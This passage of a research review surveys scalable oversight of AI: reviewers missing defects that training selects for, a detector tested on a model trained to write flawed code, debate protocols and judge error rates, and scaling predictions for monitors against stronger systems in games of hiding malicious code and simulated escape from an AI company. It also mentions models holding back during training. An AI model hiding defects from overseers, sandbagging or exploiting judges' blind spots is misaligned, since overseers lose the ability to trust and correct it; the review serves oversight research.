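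The critique covers one of the three settings in full and doesn't repeat the human study. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect there. They found that 35% of the starting model's programs were correct. If that figure held after training, reviewers who had only become more willing to approve would have been wrong about 38% of the time. The actual reviewers were wrong 46% of the time, so their d′ probably fell as well.

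The reviewers' measured failures are therefore reasonable evidence about those outputs, but weak evidence that ordinary training produces them. The flawed set-up also resembles a situation that may become common, where a task is too hard for the model to get right and for the raters to check, so approval has little to do with correctness. But in the repaired experiment, being right was the easier way to get approval.

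Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had an AUC of 0.993 on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it was little better than guessing on their own model, so a detector that works on deliberately trained misbehaviour may miss misbehaviour that arises unintentionally.

### When the output is safety research

The selection argument has higher stakes when applied to research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. One plan is to have AI agents do a growing share of this research, including producing the evidence on whether the next, stronger model is safe to use. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this plan could fail even if no agent is trying to sabotage it.

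The argument starts from tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding whether an honesty test on today's models is evidence about a stronger one. An agent trained on human judgements of this work will make mistakes, and those that survive training will tend to be the ones reviewers don't notice. Some will also be unlike human mistakes. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested, and a reviewer might not think to check for this. Agents can also produce far more work than people can read carefully, and eventually they may rely on arguments that no person can follow.

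Correct results can also mislead if they share an assumption. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each of ten papers doubles the odds that it is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1 in favour of safety. If all ten depend on the same doubtful theory of how models behave, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, and the odds are closer to 2 to 1. Agents that share training data, and often weights, are especially likely to produce results that depend on the same assumption.

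Researchers in other fields correct such errors over time because failures, such as a collapsed bridge or a failed drug, expose them. Bowkis and colleagues say that alignment research can't rely on this, since an overconfident assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

No one seems to have replied directly to the paper, but Carlsmith (2025) had already made a more hopeful case in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, noting that much alignment work consists of ordinary experiments and that people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. Carlsmith also thinks other alignment work may be unusually hard to evaluate. Consistent with the hopeful part, Anthropic recently reported that Claude, working autonomously, found training fixes for all ten categories of alignment failure it tackled, as scored by public benchmarks, without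 making the models less capable. Bowkis and colleagues would presumably accept that result but ask whether the benchmarks measure what matters, which is the judgement they expect people to get wrong.

The argument is incomplete because human researchers also write for reviewers' approval, and the paper gives reasons, but no measurements, for thinking that errors are harder to find in AI research than in human research. A reader study could measure the difference by having the same scientists look for naturally occurring errors in papers by people and by AI agents, matched for topic and length.

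### How many errors can an overseer make?

Scalable oversight replaces one hard judgement with many easier ones, so theorists ask how many of the easier judgements can be wrong before the overall answer is wrong.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies a single untrusted AI whose work depends on many human judgements. It calls the work robust if the result stays the same when any fraction ε of those judgements changes. A person can check robust work by sampling the judgements. If ε is 10%, the AI has to misreport more than a tenth of them to alter the result, and 30 random checks would catch at least one misreport 96% of the time. The number of checks needed grows with 1/ε, not with the size of the task. If the result depends on every single judgement, sampling is not enough and a person has to check them all.

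People's errors count towards the same allowance. If people are wrong on 6% of the judgements, the AI needs to misreport only another 4% to change the result, so reaching 95% certainty takes about 75 checks instead of 30. If people are wrong on 10%, no amount of checking is enough, because their errors alone could change the result. These percentages are shares of all judgements, and they count false alarms as errors. In the EduPanel study, the experts got about 21% of the analysed scores wrong.

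In debate, a second AI searches for the defects. One debater, usually called Alice, defends a claim by splitting it into smaller claims, and an opponent, Bob, picks one to attack. They repeat this until a person can judge the claim that remains. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 do not, and Bob has about a one in four chance of picking one of those at random. If she says that only 50 do, her claim could fail because of one paper that does not, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

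If every level of the argument is like the 66 papers, Bob has a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie in a debate three levels deep. Repeating the debate about 190 times would expose the lie 95% of the time, and 190 is far fewer than the almost one million smallest claims in the full argument. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions.

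The proof assumes that the judge is right. Over many rounds, even rare false alarms can make an honest player lose. Suppose Alice loses if the judge rejects any of her claims. If the judge wrongly rejects 10% of true claims, an honest Alice would almost certainly lose at least one of the 190 rounds. To survive them all 95% of the time, she needs a judge who wrongly rejects fewer than 0.03% of true claims. A majority vote of 13 people who each err independently 10% of the time would be accurate enough.

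But a vote doesn't help if everyone misjudges the same true claims, and Bob is looking for exactly those claims. People who misjudge only 1% of possible questions can still be wrong every time if an opponent who knows their weaknesses chooses the questions. An error rate measured on ordinary questions is therefore a poor guide to how often judges will be wrong in a debate. Researchers need to test judges on the questions that skilled debaters lead them to.

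*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) builds a similar requirement into a protocol in which a person questions a single AI and accepts a claim only if it passes a series of checks. Each check has a known limit on its chance of passing a false claim. If the limit is 30%, a false claim passes five checks less than 0.3% of the time. But the AI's answers influence what the person asks next, so the limit has to hold after every possible conversation, which a study can't establish by measuring only the average across conversations.

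The acceptable error rate also depends on how much damage one mistake can do. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on a model trained through debate. The training is meant to keep the model's error rate below some limit, provided that human judgements are good enough on the questions people judge and that the model doesn't hold back during training. The argument applies only to low-stakes work. An agent with an error rate of 0.1% gets about ten out of 10,000 decisions wrong, which is tolerable if each mistake takes an afternoon to fix but not if one can destroy a company.

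Debate has had mixed results in practice. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people and AI models judged debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. In one version, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79% (p = 0.068). The results may also depend heavily on which discoveries the researchers chose, since there were only ten.

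### Stronger systems, same overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, try to predict how oversight will fare as systems get stronger. They borrow the Elo ratings of chess. If the overseer has a rating of E_G at some task and the system trying to evade it has E_H, the overseer succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A player has a 50% chance of winning against an opponent with an equal rating, and a 9% chance against one rated 400 points higher. The researchers had AI models of varying strength play both roles in four games, and measured how much each role's rating rose with a model's general ability. In debates, general ability raised a model's rating as a judge but not as a debater. In a game about hiding malicious code in programs, it helped the attacker more than the defender.

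They then considered a chain in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step must succeed, so a chain of three steps that each succeed 80% of the time succeeds only 51% of the time. With the best number of steps, and a gap of 400 points in general ability, the predicted success rates were 52% for debate, 14% for the party game Mafia, 10% for hidden code and 9% for a simulated escape from an AI company. The rate for debate is close to the 50% that a judge would get by guessing.

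These predictions extend straight lines fitted to models from 2025 and earlier, and they carry the same risk as extending a curve of detection against difficulty. All the players were AI models, and Engels and colleagues say that people would often have found the hidden code obvious. Stronger attackers won mainly because their malicious code worked more often. Working code from a stronger model was no more likely to fool the defender, so greater ability did not make defects subtler in this game.

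How well human reviewers will detect defects depends on how fast the task rating of AI systems rises relative to theirs, which nobody appears to have measured. If each new model gained 100 points and the reviewers' rating stayed the same, their success rate would fall from 50% to 36%, 24%, 15% and 9% over four models. Measuring the real figures would require a stable panel of reviewers who check fresh outputs from each new model at a fixed false-alarm rate.

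The arguments in this section depend on different measurements:

| Argument | What it needs | Nearest measurement with people |
|---|---|---|
| More reviewers catch more | How often reviewers miss the same defect | Fix rates for six defects (Dissanayake and colleagues) |
| Training selects for unnoticed defects | Detection on natural defects before and after training | Wen and colleagues, with flawed training |
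| Sampling can check robust work | The share of all judgements that are wrong | EduPanel, for scores of teaching videos |
| Debate exposes lies | Misses and false alarms on the claims debaters choose | Final accuracy in debates |
| Repeated checks can verify a claim | The worst chance of passing a false claim after any conversation | None known |
| Overseers keep up with stronger systems | How detection changes from model to model | None known |

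### Reference standards beyond the experts

All of these measurements need a reference standard, which is usually a panel of experts. A panel stops working once the outputs are too difficult for the experts to judge as well. Each alternative covers only part of the problem.

In mathematics, computers can check proofs. Anthropic has published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude wrote largely on its own in 11 days. Researchers could use such proofs to label test material that no expert could label reliably. They could take an AI's ordinary written argument, have a system formally prove or disprove each step, and see which false steps mathematicians notice. Some steps would have no label, because failing to find a proof doesn't show that a step is false. The method also can't be used to judge whether the theorem is worth proving.

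A large set of tests can also serve as the reference standard for programs. Wen and colleagues used an average of 34 tests per program, which revealed defects in programs that had passed every reviewer's test. Such a set works as a standard only while it is stronger than the tests used in training. If developers rewarded the model for passing all 34 tests, the remaining defects would be those the tests miss. Running the code also doesn't help if nobody has written down the rule it breaks, as Zietsman points out about a company's unpublished policies.

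With either kind of check, researchers can hide the answer from the judges and then score their judgements against it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses this approach to test whether debate helps a weaker AI judge recognise correct work in domains with verifiable answers. Success there doesn't guarantee success on a safety assessment or a legal strategy, which has no such check.

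Later events can also show whether an output was defective, as when a forecast comes true, a customer finds a bug or another laboratory fails to repeat a result. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI agents the notes and data from research projects that finished after the agents' training data ended, so that the outcome is known but the agents can't have memorised it. This is one of the few ways to test judgement about which line of research will work. But projects with a clear outcome are probably easier to judge than those that never reached one. Outcomes are also noisy, since a careless analysis can reach the right conclusion by luck. And some defects have no visible consequences until it is too late to use them as data.

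The remaining option is to let non-specialists stand in for experts, as Anthropic proposed in 2022, and score them against specialists' answers such as those in *FindTheFlaws*. Of these approaches, only this one works for nearly any subject, including those that call for judgement. It can provide quite convincing grounds for rejecting an oversight method, because a method that doesn't help novices check work that experts understand is unlikely to help experts check work that nobody understands.

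A success is harder to interpret. As in the aneurysm study, the test can't reveal mistakes that the whole profession makes. Novices also differ from experts in ways that may matter. For example, they know that others understand the subject better, which makes it easier for them to distrust their own judgement. Researchers could repeat the test with first-year students, graduates and working specialists all checking the same material, to see whether the benefit shrinks as reviewers approach the limit of what anyone knows. They could also run it in mathematics, where they can use formal proofs to find errors that the specialists missed and so judge how far to trust the specialists' answers.
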